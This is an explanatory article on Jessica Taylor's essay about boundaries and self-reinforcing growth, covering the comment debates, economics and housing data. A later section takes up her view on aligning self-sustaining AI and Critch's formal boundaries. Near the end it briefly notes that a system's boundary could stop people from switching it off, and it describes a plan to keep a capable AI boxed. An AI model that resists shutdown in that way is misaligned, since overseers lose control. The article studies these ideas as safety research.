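# Jessica Taylor's "Boundaries enable positive material-informational feedback loops"

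## What the post argues

*Boundaries enable positive material-informational feedback loops* is a short 2018 essay in which Jessica Taylor argues that anything that grows by reinvesting what it makes generally needs a boundary to avoid losing the surplus. Animals, companies and countries all grow this way. They take in energy or goods, turn them into more, and reinvest the surplus. The boundary that protects it can be physical, like skin, or abstract, like a property right.

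Taylor studied computer science at Stanford and is a former research fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The essay does not mention AI. She wrote it for her own blog and cross-posted it to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, AI and much else. Chipmonk (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, a reading list on that forum, dates the cross-post to 22 December 2018. Her label at the top, of the kind LessWrong writers use to show how sure they are, is "obvious once considered, I think". The label fits some steps of the argument better than others.

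### Growth that feeds on itself

A feedback loop is a process whose output goes back in as input. In a positive feedback loop, having more now produces more later. For example, a farmer who saves part of the harvest as seed can plant a larger field next spring and harvest more. "Positive" refers to the direction of the effect, so a harmful process such as an epidemic can also be a positive feedback loop. Engineers usually use "negative feedback" to mean a process that counteracts change, as a thermostat does when it shuts off the furnace in a warm room. Taylor uses "negative feedback loop" more loosely, for any process that loses or limits what it has as it runs.

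Taylor argues that anyone who wants to get something big done almost certainly needs positive feedback loops, because hardly anyone starts out able to do everything the project requires. The early work has to produce things that make the later work possible. One of her examples is economy-management games such as Factorio, in which the player builds machines whose products are used to build more machines. Her real-world example is industrializing economies.

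She then divides goods into informational and material ones. Informational goods, such as software and inventions, stay usable indefinitely once produced. Economists call them nonrivalrous because any number of people can use them at once. Material goods, such as energy and manufactured products, are rivalrous. For example, two people can't burn the same liter of fuel, and nobody can copy it cheaply.

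Any lasting feedback loop contains both material and information. Software runs on computers, and inventions depend on workshops and on people who need to eat, so producing information always requires something physical. Taylor sets aside how to keep information usable, which she regards as a problem of organization and communication. Material goods have the further problem that someone can take them. If a thief copies a blueprint, the owner may face a new competitor but still has the blueprint, whereas the owner of a stolen lathe no longer has the lathe.

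Taylor then asks why, if growth feeds on itself, it hasn't already made food and housing trivially easy to provide. She grants that such loops have taken over the world to some extent, but finds them much slower than a simple model predicts. Her example is the average cost of a new American house, which she says had quadrupled in sixty years after adjusting for inflation. She attributes the slow growth to losses. If a workshop uses one machine to build a second, and someone carries off the second, the workshop loses the growth that machine would have brought. In Taylor's terms, what would have been a positive feedback loop is now a negative one, because it leaks goods faster than it produces them.

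That conclusion is stronger than the example supports. A workshop that builds ten machines a year and loses three still grows, only more slowly, and it shrinks only when losses exceed production. Taylor's wording does include this comparison of rates, but she doesn't estimate how fast goods leak from real economies or give any reason to think the losses come close to what those economies produce. This step explains how a loop can fail, but it would need numbers on leakage to explain why the world isn't richer.

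### Inside and outside

Taylor argues that keeping material goods available for later use is a security problem, and that solving security problems generally requires boundaries. Someone or something has to mark off a region of material space so that the goods inside don't leak out. The boundary can be a porous barrier or active policing, which let some things pass while holding others back. A loop that takes in raw materials could not survive if its boundary were completely closed.

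Taylor also makes a separate claim about boundaries, which is easy to confuse with the claim that growth depends in practice on barriers. She says that however a boundary is enforced, it has to exist in some geometrical sense before it means anything to say that energy is increasing "within this system". Nobody can tell whether a stock has grown without first settling which things belong to it. A line on a map is enough for that purpose, even though it keeps nobody out. This claim is close to true by definition, which may be why the whole thesis feels obvious. The claim about barriers is empirical and could fail in particular cases. For example, goods that nobody wants and nothing wears away would need no protection.

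Taylor's first example is an animal that keeps its body temperature steady. The animal uses energy from its food to heat itself, and if the heat escapes into the cold air, the animal loses the benefit of that energy. Skin slows the heat loss. Taylor compares the particles of cold air to people who walk off with someone's resources.

With stored food, the leak is nourishment lost to bacteria and mold. Sealed containers and refrigerators are both boundaries against them, and Taylor describes a refrigerator as a region of air colder than the air outside. She doesn't discuss how the two differ. A sealed jar keeps new microbes out, while a refrigerator's walls keep out the heat that microbes already on the food need to multiply quickly. So a boundary can protect goods even from a threat already inside it, by shutting out something the threat depends on.

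Property rights form a boundary that is mostly in people's heads and needs no wall. People broadly agree about who owns what and, for various reasons, aren't motivated to take each other's things. The leak in this case is theft. A grocer can leave crates of apples on the sidewalk because most passers-by treat them as hers, so she can count on the money from selling them to buy next week's stock. Taylor finds such loops especially easy to see under capitalism.

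Trust networks are the loosest of Taylor's examples. She observes that any complex ecosystem has niches for parasites and predators. People respond by roughly sorting others into those they trust and those they don't, and they give resources more readily to the people they trust. A loan to a reliable friend tends to come back, perhaps as help in a bad year, because the friend belongs to a system that also contains the lender, whereas a loan to a swindler is lost. Resources leak out when parasites and predators outside the network extract them from its members. This boundary is much less literal than skin. The members may live on different continents, and Taylor herself calls the sets fuzzy, so it is hard to see in what sense the boundary is geometrical. It seems to be only a rough list of who is in the network.

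Taylor also uses "security" broadly. The word usually concerns adversaries such as burglars and spies, but she extends it to cold air, which has no aims, and to microbes, which she calls semi-agentic because they behave somewhat as if they had goals. She admits that this usage may be nonstandard, and defends it on the ground that all these threats lie on one spectrum and that people can deal with them in "some of the same ways". A solid wall, for example, keeps out both wind and burglars. But burglars, unlike wind, can adapt to defenses. Insulation that kept heat in last winter will do so again this winter, whereas a lock that worked last year may fail once thieves have learned to pick it. Microbes, which evolve, are somewhere in between. This difference doesn't refute Taylor's limited claim, but it means that a good solution to heat loss may do little to stop embezzlement.

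### Effects beyond the boundary

Taylor argues that no part of the world is causally closed, so no boundary completely isolates what is inside it. Every positive feedback loop therefore affects things outside it, and she calls these effects externalities. What happens inside the loop matters to the outside world only to the extent that it eventually affects it. A wise designer therefore anticipates the externalities and sets up the loop so that, overall, they are what the designer wants.

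In the first version of the post, Taylor went further and wrote that there was no point in creating a positive feedback loop unless its externalities were mostly positive. This confused one commenter on LessWrong, who knew the word "externalities" from economics. *What, Exactly, Are Negative Externalities?*, an article from the American Institute for Economic Research, quotes the standard definition from the Nobel laureate George Stigler: an effect, good or bad, on a person "who was not a party to the decision". The commenter guessed that Taylor meant effects that leak out through the boundary, but still couldn't see why those had to be good. They thought it should be enough for the effects that stayed inside to be good, since the people running the loop capture those.

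Taylor replied that she was not using the economists' definition, and that the commenter's guess was right. She described whatever happens inside a boundary without ever affecting the outside as epiphenomenal. But she conceded that it could still be important, for instance if the boundary contains moral patients, beings whose welfare counts for its own sake. That made her sentence wrong, so she added an exception to it: "unless the boundary contains things that have intrinsic value". The commenter accepted the explanation but pointed out that she had used economic terms earlier in the post and had never defined this one.

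Taylor and Stigler define externalities differently. When a bakery sells a loaf, the customer's breakfast is an externality in Taylor's sense because it happens outside the bakery, but not in Stigler's, because the customer chose to buy the loaf. Smoke from the bakery that drifts into a neighbor's kitchen is an externality under both definitions.

The edit matters because people live inside countries and families. Under Taylor's original wording, a country would have been pointless unless it did some good to foreigners. With the exception, a country can be worth building for the sake of its citizens. The original rule still applies to loops that contain nothing valuable in itself, such as an automated factory with nobody in it. However fast that factory grows, its growth is worthless if nothing useful ever leaves it.

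Externalities can also affect the loop that caused them, because a loop depends on the surroundings it changes. For example, microbes in a food store multiply until they have eaten the food, and then they stop. Taylor calls loops "environmentally sustainable" to the extent that they avoid exhausting themselves like this. Her use of the phrase concerns the loop's future more than the health of nature.

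Taylor mainly contrasts production with conquest. Both compound, and she refers readers to the blogger Ben Hoffman on this point. In *Talents*, Hoffman describes a villager who bakes bread and saves some seed corn even though someone else is hungry, because planting it will feed people better in the long run. He then imagines a gang of archers attacking the village and offering a shield to anyone who makes arrows for them. More arrows increase the need for shields, which gives people a reason to make more arrows. (Hoffman thanks Taylor for the shields metaphor.) Eventually the baker accepts shields as payment too, shields become the village's money, and a stockpile of them no longer shows whether its owner got rich from bread or from arrows. Wealth can compound either way, so only a loop's externalities, not its growth rate, show which kind it is.

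Taylor states without argument that production is much more sustainable than conquest, a point about endurance, whereas Hoffman is concerned with harm. Conquest is likely less sustainable because conquerors live on what other people have made. An army that pays its soldiers in loot needs a steady supply of neighbors to rob, and every victory leaves fewer of them. Production also uses up resources, such as ore and soil, so the difference is one of degree.

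Bringing more of the process inside the boundary can make a loop more sustainable. Taylor's example is a growing country that consumes so much iron that it drives up the price, and so considers opening its own iron mines, a policy called import replacement. Domestic mines would make the inside of the boundary more like an economy in its own right, less exposed to foreign markets. The ore will still run out some day, and iron from the new mines may cost more than imported iron did, a possibility Taylor doesn't discuss.

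Taylor notes that it isn't always good for a loop to last, either, and that a process like rotting is better off exhausting itself. A designer can make a loop last longer by building in limits, since a process with negative as well as positive feedback can slow down before it destroys what it depends on. A fishing fleet that ties up boats when catches fall will probably outlast one that buys bigger nets. Negative feedback is useful here, which is a little awkward because earlier in the essay boundaries were there to prevent it. Taylor uses the same term for a store with a hole in it, a fleet with a quota, and the habit of giving away a tenth of one's income, which she criticizes in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good. Readers have to work out from context whether each loss is a fault or a safeguard.

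### Six questions for a planner

Taylor ends by suggesting that anyone trying to do something big should use one or more positive feedback loops and ask six questions about each. A baker who owns one shop and wants several could answer them like this.

1. What process turns stuff into more stuff? Taylor calls it the generator. In the bakery it consists of the oven, the flour, the staff and the recipes, which together yield bread that sells for more than it cost to make. The bread itself doesn't go back in. The profit does, when it buys a second oven. The recipes are informational goods, so a second shop can use them for nothing, but it can't use the first shop's oven.

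2. Within what boundary do the resources increase? The obvious answer is the business, with its premises, equipment and bank account. The baker could also draw the line around business and household together, and the choice changes what counts as a loss. Money that the baker takes home leaks out of the business but stays within the household.

3. How does the baker reduce leakage? Locks and a careful count of the till help against theft, and insulation on the oven saves gas. Bread that goes stale on the shelf may well be the bigger loss. No wall will prevent that, though baking fewer loaves on slow days might. A loaf that someone buys isn't a leak in the sense that matters, because money comes back for it.

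4. What are the externalities? Breakfast for the town, delivery vans at four in the morning, perhaps the closure of an older bakery down the road. On Taylor's definition they all count, including the breakfasts that people were glad to pay for.

5. How environmentally sustainable is the loop? The town eats only so much bread. If a third shop draws most of its customers from the two already open, the business is using up its market much as microbes use up a store of food.

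6. Does the loop have limits built in that help it last? The baker might decide to open a new shop only after the existing ones have sold out by noon for six months running. The rule would cost some growth in good years. It would also stop the baker from borrowing money for another oven after the town has stopped buying more bread.

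## The objection from economics

A commenter on *Boundaries enable positive material-informational feedback loops* asked what the essay adds to economics. The commenter accepted the idea as a criticism of parts of effective altruism, but found it hard to apply more widely. Many people do valuable work simply by selling goods and services on the world market. The boundary around that activity is presumably the global economy, and the commenter couldn't see how thinking about it would help an individual. For example, a freelance translator needs to know what to charge and which clients will pay, and learning that she works inside the world economy is of little use to her.

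Economists have studied property rights, trade, finance, the division of labor and the growth of poor countries for decades. The critic complained that anyone who starts again with a new framework gives up a lot of tested work, and so should first explain what is wrong with the existing frameworks and how the new one fixes it. The critic did not mean that Taylor's points were obvious.

Taylor answered that markets handle some goods badly, especially goods that are hard to evaluate, so a more general theory is needed. The critic replied that economists already have theories for such cases, such as the theory of the firm, which tries to explain why people form companies when they could trade with each other as individuals. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that people often produce more as a team, but that it's hard to tell how much each member of a team contributed. If four movers carry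 a piano upstairs, the customer can't see which of them was barely lifting, so each is tempted to slack off. Someone has to watch the movers, and the watcher needs a reason not to slack off too. Alchian and Demsetz's solution is to let the watcher keep whatever money remains after everyone else has been paid, so that she earns less if she misses any slacking.

Taylor could describe slacking as leakage, since wages go out and no work comes back. But Alchian and Demsetz also explain why the firm has a boundary and who should own what is inside it. Taylor tells a planner to find the boundary and reduce the losses across it, but gives no comparable account of where a firm's boundary should be.

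### The case for starting over

Taylor's main defense was that her model applies more broadly than economic theory. She built it from materialism and control theory, the engineering study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback, rather than from the rational agents of economics. It therefore covers biology and society as well as markets, and lets people carry intuitions from one to another. The theory of the firm, by contrast, doesn't explain biological boundaries such as skin. Taylor also found that writing the ideas down helped her understand them, and thought that many people, including effective altruists, overlook them even if they are obvious.

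Taylor also had a low opinion of the average work in economics, though she thought the best was pretty good, and she considered the field ideological. Even when she took a model from economists, she wanted to derive it herself before relying on it. The critic asked how she could know that such derivations, which have to simplify the world, come anywhere close to explaining it. Taylor replied that academic models are simplified too. She added that the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed to hold up when other researchers repeated the studies, had left her unconvinced that academics outside the sciences and engineering check their work well. She checks her own models for logical soundness and for fit with what she already knows, which is a sensible way to screen ideas but a weaker test than making a prediction that could turn out wrong.

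Ben Hoffman, whose essay on production and conquest Taylor had cited, took her side. He argued that people can learn the important concepts of economics, such as comparative advantage and asymmetric information, without adopting the discipline's whole framework, whereas nobody can really understand momentum or energy in physics outside the mathematical theory they belong to. He said he might likewise recommend Augustine for a particular insight without suggesting that anyone adopt the whole system of Catholic thought. He thought critics should name a specific model or book that would improve the argument, or a standard objection that it has to answer.

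The critic countered that economies are complicated and often counterintuitive, and that academics have already made and corrected many of the mistakes a newcomer will make. Taylor's attempt to restate comparative advantage gives this reply some support. In her terms, different places have different generators, and a loop grows faster if it uses the more efficient ones and moves goods between them. Taken literally, this describes absolute advantage, where each good comes from whoever makes it most efficiently. Comparative advantage is the more surprising result that two places can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

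Suppose a large town can make 30 tons of flour or 10 tons of cloth in a month, and a small town can make 8 tons of either. The large town is better at both. If each town spends half the month on each good, together they make 19 tons of flour and 9 of cloth. If the small town instead makes only cloth, it produces 8 tons, and the large town can make the ninth ton in a tenth of the month and spend the rest on flour. Together they then make 27 tons of flour and the same 9 tons of cloth. They gain because the large town gives up 3 tons of flour for each ton of cloth it makes, while the small town gives up only 1. Taylor mentions "conversion ratios", so her model could probably accommodate this calculation, but her short version of comparative advantage omits it, even though it shows why the concept is valuable.

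### When good trades fail

Asymmetric information means one side of a deal knows something the other doesn't. Taylor restated it as information that someone produces in one location and doesn't communicate to others. The critic then asked whether she could use her framework to derive the best-known consequence of asymmetric information, that people often fail to agree on deals that would benefit them both.

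The classic case is the used-car market that Akerlof analyzed in *The Market for "Lemons"*. Owners know how good their cars are and buyers don't, so buyers will pay only for average quality. As Cato Unbound's *The End of Asymmetric Information* (2015) explains, owners of above-average cars then stop selling them, which lowers the average and makes buyers offer even less.

For example, suppose cars are worth anything from nothing to $10,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and every car is worth 50 percent more to a buyer, so every car should be sold. At a price of $6,000, only owners whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. Those cars are worth $3,000 on average to their owners and $4,500 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $6,000. If the price drops to $4,500, the owners of the better cars stop selling, and the average car on offer is worth only $3,375 to a buyer. At every price,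 the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than the price, so the market collapses. It would survive if cars were worth more than twice as much to buyers as to owners.

Taylor answered that her framework could "kind of" derive such failures. Some systems do better by hiding certain information, and others by trading only when they know they will gain something they need. When two such systems meet, they may pass up a trade that would have helped both. This explains how a good trade can fail, but Akerlof's model also gives the conditions under which it will fail, and so suggests remedies. Cato Unbound gives the example of the odometer, which lets buyers see how far a car has been driven. Taylor's sketch would need a measure of how much each side knows before it could do the same.

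### Competition and the research lab

The critic's most damaging point was about competition. Economies contain more or less rational people, who notice opportunities and act on them. If a certain kind of business earns unusually high returns, other people will start similar businesses until the returns fall to about what any investment of similar risk would earn. The critic called such patterns "anti-inductive" because they tend to stop working once people discover them. A model of goods flowing in and out of a boundary doesn't predict this, because bacteria and cold air don't notice profitable businesses and copy them.

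The argument arose over an example in which Taylor applied her questions for planners to a research lab, which she described as one of her major plans. The critic was unimpressed with advice such as making the lab a nice place to work and recruiting less once researchers have made the easy discoveries, and asked what it added to common sense and standard practice.

Taylor agreed that the plan looks obvious when spelled out. But she argued that not everyone looks for sustainable loops with good effects on the outside world, and not everyone works through all the steps. Doing so had made her more confident that the lab was a good idea and had raised further questions, such as how often the lab would produce spinoff businesses and how profitable they would be. This is a reasonable defense of a checklist, since it can be useful even if nothing in it is new.

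The critic then applied the point about competition to the lab, arguing that if such labs earned unusual returns, someone would probably be running them already, and that if Taylor found a better way to run one, other labs could copy it. Taylor called this "a really good point". She said it touched on parts of her strategy that the essay didn't explain, including "asymmetric weapons", a phrase LessWrong writers use for methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong.

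Her concession weakens the planning advice more than the central thesis. Competition drives returns down to a normal level, but a business that reinvests normal returns still grows, provided it doesn't lose them. Copying can also be slow, since a lab's methods may depend on skills that its staff can't easily write down. But the objection exposes a gap in Taylor's division of goods, in which only material goods pose a security problem. A rival who copies a lab's methods removes nothing from inside the boundary, yet the lab grows more slowly because its methods now earn it less.

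### Why houses cost so much

Housing is the best test of the two approaches because Taylor used it as evidence. She claimed that the cost of a new American house had quadrupled in sixty years, and gave this as an example of "cost disease", which she attributed to parasitic and predatory processes. She said that an introductory economics course would not have taught her this, and that the closest idea she had found in economics was guard labor, the work of people paid to protect property and enforce rules.

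The economist William Baumol, who introduced the idea of cost disease, explained it without referring to parasites. Suppose a factory worker makes 10 radios an hour and earns $10, while a barber gives two haircuts an hour and also earns $10. Better machines then let the factory worker make 20 radios an hour, and her pay doubles. The barber still gives two haircuts an hour, but he may leave for the factory unless his pay rises too. If his pay also doubles, the labor cost of a haircut rises from $5 to $10, while that of a radio stays at $1. Wei (2012), in *Baumol's Cost Disease*, summarizes Baumol's conclusion that prices in health care and education are bound to outpace inflation because those services depend heavily on labor.

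The two sides were partly using "cost disease" in different senses. The blog essay *Considerations On Cost Disease* notes that the term once referred only to Baumol's theory, but that the economist Tyler Cowen uses it for rising costs in general. Taylor seems to use it in the general sense, in which houses can have cost disease even if Baumol's mechanism isn't the cause.

Taylor argued that the price of construction labor and materials could hardly explain the rise in home prices. She cited an index from *Engineering News-Record*, a trade magazine, which tracks the price of a fixed bundle of both. The bundle rose from $375 in 1950 to $3,539 in 2000, roughly in line with inflation, while home prices rose from $2,939 to $199,600.

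Her home prices are wrong, however. The US Census Bureau's historical table puts the median home value at $2,938 in 1940, $7,354 in 1950 and $119,600 in 2000. Taylor's figure for 1950 is within a dollar of the Bureau's figure for 1940, and her figure for 2000 differs from the Bureau's by a single digit. She probably read the wrong row for 1950 and mistyped the number for 2000.

| | 1950 | 2000 | Increase |
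|---|---|---|---|
| Construction labor and materials | $375 | $3,539 | 9.4 times |
| Home prices, Taylor's figures | $2,939 | $199,600 | 68 times |
| Median home value, Census Bureau | $7,354 | $119,600 | 16 times |
| Consumer price index | 24.1 | 172.2 | 7.1 times |

Taylor's figures imply that home prices rose about 7.2 times as much as the cost of labor and materials over fifty years, a difference of 4 percent a year. With the corrected figures, they rose about 1.7 times as much, a difference of roughly 1 percent a year.

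The same Census table may also be the source of the claim that costs quadrupled. Adjusted for inflation, the median value rose by a factor of 3.9, from $30,600 in 1940 to $119,600 in 2000. But those figures are for the typical owner-occupied home, including its land, not the cost of a new house. Taylor tried to rule out land as the whole explanation by noting that building a house cost about $300,000 in 2018. Without a figure for an earlier year, though, that can't show how much building costs had grown.

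Taylor is partly right: home values did rise faster than the price of labor and materials, so higher wages alone don't explain the increase. But the part left to explain is much smaller than she thought. The critic had suggested that Americans were buying bigger and better houses, and that regulation had raised prices. Taylor rejected the first explanation because people would have to value a house in the style of 2000 six times as highly as one in the style of 1950. With the correct figures, they would need to value it less than twice as highly. The average new single-family house grew from about 1,000 square feet to almost 2,300 over the same period, so size could account for much of the gap, although the Census medians also include older and smaller homes.

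On regulation, the critic pointed to public choice theory, which studies how voters, officials and interest groups pursue their own ends through politics. Taylor objected that it assumes regulations serve people's interests, then realized she had confused it with social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into group decisions. Public choice theorists write a great deal about rent seeking, the pursuit of income through political favors instead of production. Rent seeking is close to what Taylor means by parasitism.

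Asked for her own explanation, Taylor said that builders may have lost knowledge, companies may have captured their regulators, people may have found more ways of pretending to work, or builders may be coordinating with each other. She admitted that such a list "isn't very enlightening on its own" and that her framework wasn't clearly better than economics at explaining house prices, though she said she had never claimed it was.

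Later research supports her suspicion that construction itself has become worse. Economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2023) that value added per construction worker was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970. Taylor's index could not have detected such a decline because it tracks the price of an hour's work, not the number of hours that go into a house.

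Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser and colleagues, in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (2024), found that the number of homes built per worker rose sharply after the Second World War and fell after 1970. They blame land-use rules that limit the size of projects. A company that can build only a few houses at a time stays small and has little reason to invest in the methods that made large postwar developments cheap. A rule can also do more damage over time without changing. Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High* gives the hypothetical example of a 1960 law capping rents at $500 a month. The law has no effect at first because rents are far lower, but as rents rise, it eventually causes a severe shortage.

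Economists still disagree about how much such rules matter. Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko, in *America's Housing Supply Problem* (2025), found that construction had slowed even in Sunbelt cities such as Dallas and Phoenix, which once built huge numbers of homes, and that prices had risen most where building had slowed most. But Schuyler Louie, John Mondragon and Johannes Wieland, in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth Across U.S. Cities* (2025), found that when incomes grew, prices and the number of homes rose by similar amounts whether building in a city was thought to be easy or hard. Because they compared cities with one another, their result doesn't settle whether rules common to most of the country have made housing more expensive everywhere.

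If land-use rules are an important cause, housing is a poor example of leakage. When a builder gets permission for five houses instead of five hundred, the other 495 are never built, so they can't be stolen. In Taylor's terms, the rules slow the generator. Homeowners who support the rules may still gain at the expense of buyers, which resembles the parasitism she had in mind, but a better boundary around the building company wouldn't stop this.

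## Links to agency and AI

Taylor's essay is about flows of material, not AI or rational agents. In the comments, she suggested defining a system's fitness by how fast and how sustainable its feedback loop is. A patch of mold and a bank can both be very fit by this definition, and assessing their fitness doesn't require deciding what either is trying to achieve.

The post's links to AI come from other writing. Taylor had written about AI in a 2017 post on self-sustaining systems. From 2022, other writers developed a mathematical account of boundaries, mainly to specify what an AI should leave alone.

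### Systems that sustain themselves

In the 2017 post, Taylor said she had come to think that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) is probably extremely hard. Aligning an AI means getting it to act in ways that are good for people. Because it isn't clear exactly what counts as AGI, she sorted systems by whether they are autopoietic, meaning that they maintain and reproduce themselves.

Taylor uses "autopoietic" more strictly. For her, an autopoietic system also expands, perhaps indefinitely, because consuming resources enables it to consume more. It could in principle do so in a world with no other such system. A group of people on an island qualifies if they can survive for a long time and develop technology. So does an economy of robots that repair themselves, build more robots, gather resources and invent things. A car doesn't qualify, and neither does a moon base that depends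 on supplies from Earth, even if it is far more sophisticated than anything on the island.

A fully automated autopoietic system starts from a single computer program. It may use people for physical work, but it doesn't need them to think for it. Taylor argues that such a system could be both good and very useful only if its program in some sense answered the question of what is good, since the system couldn't rely on people to work that out. She imagines an artificial planet where evolution runs extremely fast until it produces an alien civilization. Nobody could predict what the aliens would value, and there would be little reason to expect them to treat humans well.

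An almost fully automated system gets some human guidance, which Taylor puts at less than a million hours in total, or roughly what 500 people work in a year. The system occasionally stops to ask people a question. She thinks this only postpones the difficulty, because the system does so much thinking between questions that it still has to settle large parts of philosophy itself. She placed the main plan of her former employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in this category. The plan was to build a system that expands to a high level, stops, and then helps people with some task.

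Systems such as the Internet extend what people do but are non-autopoietic, meaning they can't produce or maintain themselves. Taylor calls such systems "just another technology". They can threaten human survival, as nuclear weapons do, but managing them doesn't require a finished theory of what is good.

Taylor's snap judgment was that humanity had about a 1 percent chance of solving the alignment problem for AGI within 20 years. After a commenter listed several separate ways this might happen, she said she felt like saying 2 percent, and wasn't sure what had changed her mind. She had tried to solve the problem herself and found that her progress didn't address the hard part. That experience and the alien planet are most of her evidence, so the case for philosophical difficulty is suggestive at best. The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that near-term philosophical mistakes would do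 much harm. He also pointed out that a competitive system needs to economize on human hours only at the start, and could use a very large number later. If he is right, Taylor's limit of a million hours excludes some of the more promising designs.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy on LessWrong, disputed the other end of her classification, ordinary automation. He argued that ordinary automation is easiest to apply where someone can measure success. Engineers can measure whether a user keeps scrolling or comes to believe a claim, but nobody knows how to measure whether a moral view is correct. So tools for persuasion will improve faster than defenses against them, and people's values may drift. Dai concluded that defending against ordinary automation also requires solving hard philosophical problems.

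Taylor shared the worry, though she preferred to call the danger "mass insanity". She compared automation to a very big gun, which can do terrible damage but has no agency, whereas a fully automated autopoietic system is more like a gun possessed by an alien soul. People can learn to use a gun well, persuade others to put it down, or defend against it, all without formalizing ethics. Dai answered that a gun in the hands of people whose values someone has corrupted doesn't seem very different from a possessed one. Taylor replied that it's hard to corrupt people's values without also damaging their grasp of facts and their general competence, so people who stay sane should have an advantage. She admitted she hadn't fully worked this out. Nazi Germany's development of the first long-range ballistic missile is some evidence against her claim.

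Taylor doesn't say how the 2017 post relates to the 2018 essay, so any connection is an interpretation. The clearest is that an autopoietic system, as she defines it, is a positive feedback loop that no longer needs outside help. Her moon base resembles the country that imports its iron, and either would become autopoietic if it brought everything it needs inside its boundary. Her advice to build limits into a loop also fits the plan for an AI that expands and then stops.

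Her rule about externalities also applies to AI, since a robot economy may contain nobody whose welfare counts. But the 2018 essay assumes a wise designer who can arrange the externalities in advance, and the 2017 post argues that arranging them is the extremely difficult part for a fully automated system. If the designer fails, a boundary makes the problem worse, because whatever stops thieves from taking a robot economy's resources may also stop people from switching it off.

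### Boundaries that hold back information

In April 2023 a commenter told Taylor that her essay was "very closely related" to a series of posts by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch (2022) defines a boundary using a Markov blanket, a concept from probability theory. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two other sets, so that once you know the blanket's values, learning about one set tells you nothing more about the other. Suppose a thermometer on an outside wall controls a boiler in the cellar. The thermometer reading is a Markov blanket between the weather and the boiler. The weather affects the boiler, but once you know the reading, knowing the weather doesn't help you predict whether the boiler is on.

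Critch divides the world into an inside, which he calls the viscera (V), a boundary, and an environment (E). The boundary has an active part (A), which the inside mostly controls, and a passive part (P), which the environment mostly controls. In a submarine, V is the crew and everything else in the hull, P is the sonar and other sensors, A is the rudder and propeller, and E is the sea. He then measures leakage in each direction from one moment, t, to the next:

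Infiltration = Agg I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfiltration = Agg I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

I(X ; Y | Z) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning Y improves a prediction of X for someone who already knows Z. It is zero if Y adds nothing. Agg combines the results over time, for instance by taking their average or maximum.

Infiltration is therefore the extent to which knowing the state of the sea helps predict what the submarine does next, for someone who already knows the state of the crew, the controls and the sensors. In a sound submarine it doesn't help, because the sea affects the crew only through the sensors. If water seeps in through a crack, knowing the pressure outside does help, and infiltration rises above zero. Exfiltration is the extent to which knowing the state of the crew helps predict the sea in a way that the rudder and propeller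 don't explain, as when shouting in the galley carries through the hull and frightens the fish.

On Critch's definition, a living system must have a boundary, and its inside (V) and boundary (A and P) must together make decisions that keep the system going. He represents those decisions as a rule that takes V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A, ignoring the environment. Such a rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. The requirement that a system perpetuate itself is similar to the idea in Taylor's 2017 post, though her systems also expand, whereas Critch requires only that they survive.

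### The leaking warehouse

Taylor and Critch mean different things when they say that boundaries leak. Suppose a warehouse holds 500 identical crates. Each day its owner adds two, and exactly three fall through a gap in the floor into a river and float away. Everyone knows these numbers, so everyone can predict that tomorrow the warehouse will hold 499 crates and three more will be in the river. Knowing more about the river wouldn't improve the first prediction, and knowing more about the warehouse wouldn't improve the second, so Critch's measures of leakage, infiltration and exfiltration, are both zero. Yet the warehouse will be empty in 500 days, which is a complete failure by Taylor's standard.

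Information can also get out without any goods leaving, as when a spy photographs the owner's ledger. This is a leak by Critch's standard but not by Taylor's.

Real losses usually involve both exfiltration and infiltration. If 5 percent of a warehouse's unknown stock disappears each day, information is exfiltrated, because anyone downstream who counts the crates can estimate how full the warehouse is. Thieves who choose which nights to break in cause infiltration, because knowing their plans would help predict tomorrow's stock. Critch's variables also describe the world in full detail, and real crates differ in their scratches and dust, so each one that left would carry a little information with it. But the amount of information has no fixed relation to the value of what is lost, and a crate of gold may reveal no more than a crate of sand. Taylor needs to know whether a loop is losing goods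 faster than it makes them, and Critch's formulas don't measure that.

### What an AI should leave alone

Taylor asks what a growing system needs in order to keep its gains, whereas Critch and the writers who followed him mostly ask which boundaries an AI should respect. Critch says his goal is to "treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences" (quoted in Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, 2023). People disagree about what they want, and their wishes are hard to read, but information and causation mean the same thing to everyone. Critch therefore speculates that respect for boundaries tends to emerge wherever living systems have to get along. In his view, a boundary can be crossed without being violated. For example, two single-celled organisms that open up to exchange DNA respect each other as long as each opens by its own decision rule.

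Lakin (2024), who maintains LessWrong's reading list on boundaries under the name Chipmonk, suggests in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* that an agent is largely safe if its membrane stays intact. For example, a bacterium survives only if its membrane holds, and a person keeps their mental integrity only if they can resist manipulation. He presents this as a bare minimum that doesn't guarantee good things will happen to anyone.

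David Dalrymple, an AI researcher known as davidad, wanted to build such a minimum into a larger plan. People would keep a very capable AI in a box and take from it only plans that provably meet certain safety criteria, including not violating human boundaries. In Lakin and davidad's *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he says his ultimate goal is to formalize rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy or, most ambitiously, shutting them out of cooperation. He also sees that a crude rule would backfire, since an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon from removing a tumor even when the patient wants it out. He hoped Critch could work out "boundary protocols" that allow for consent.

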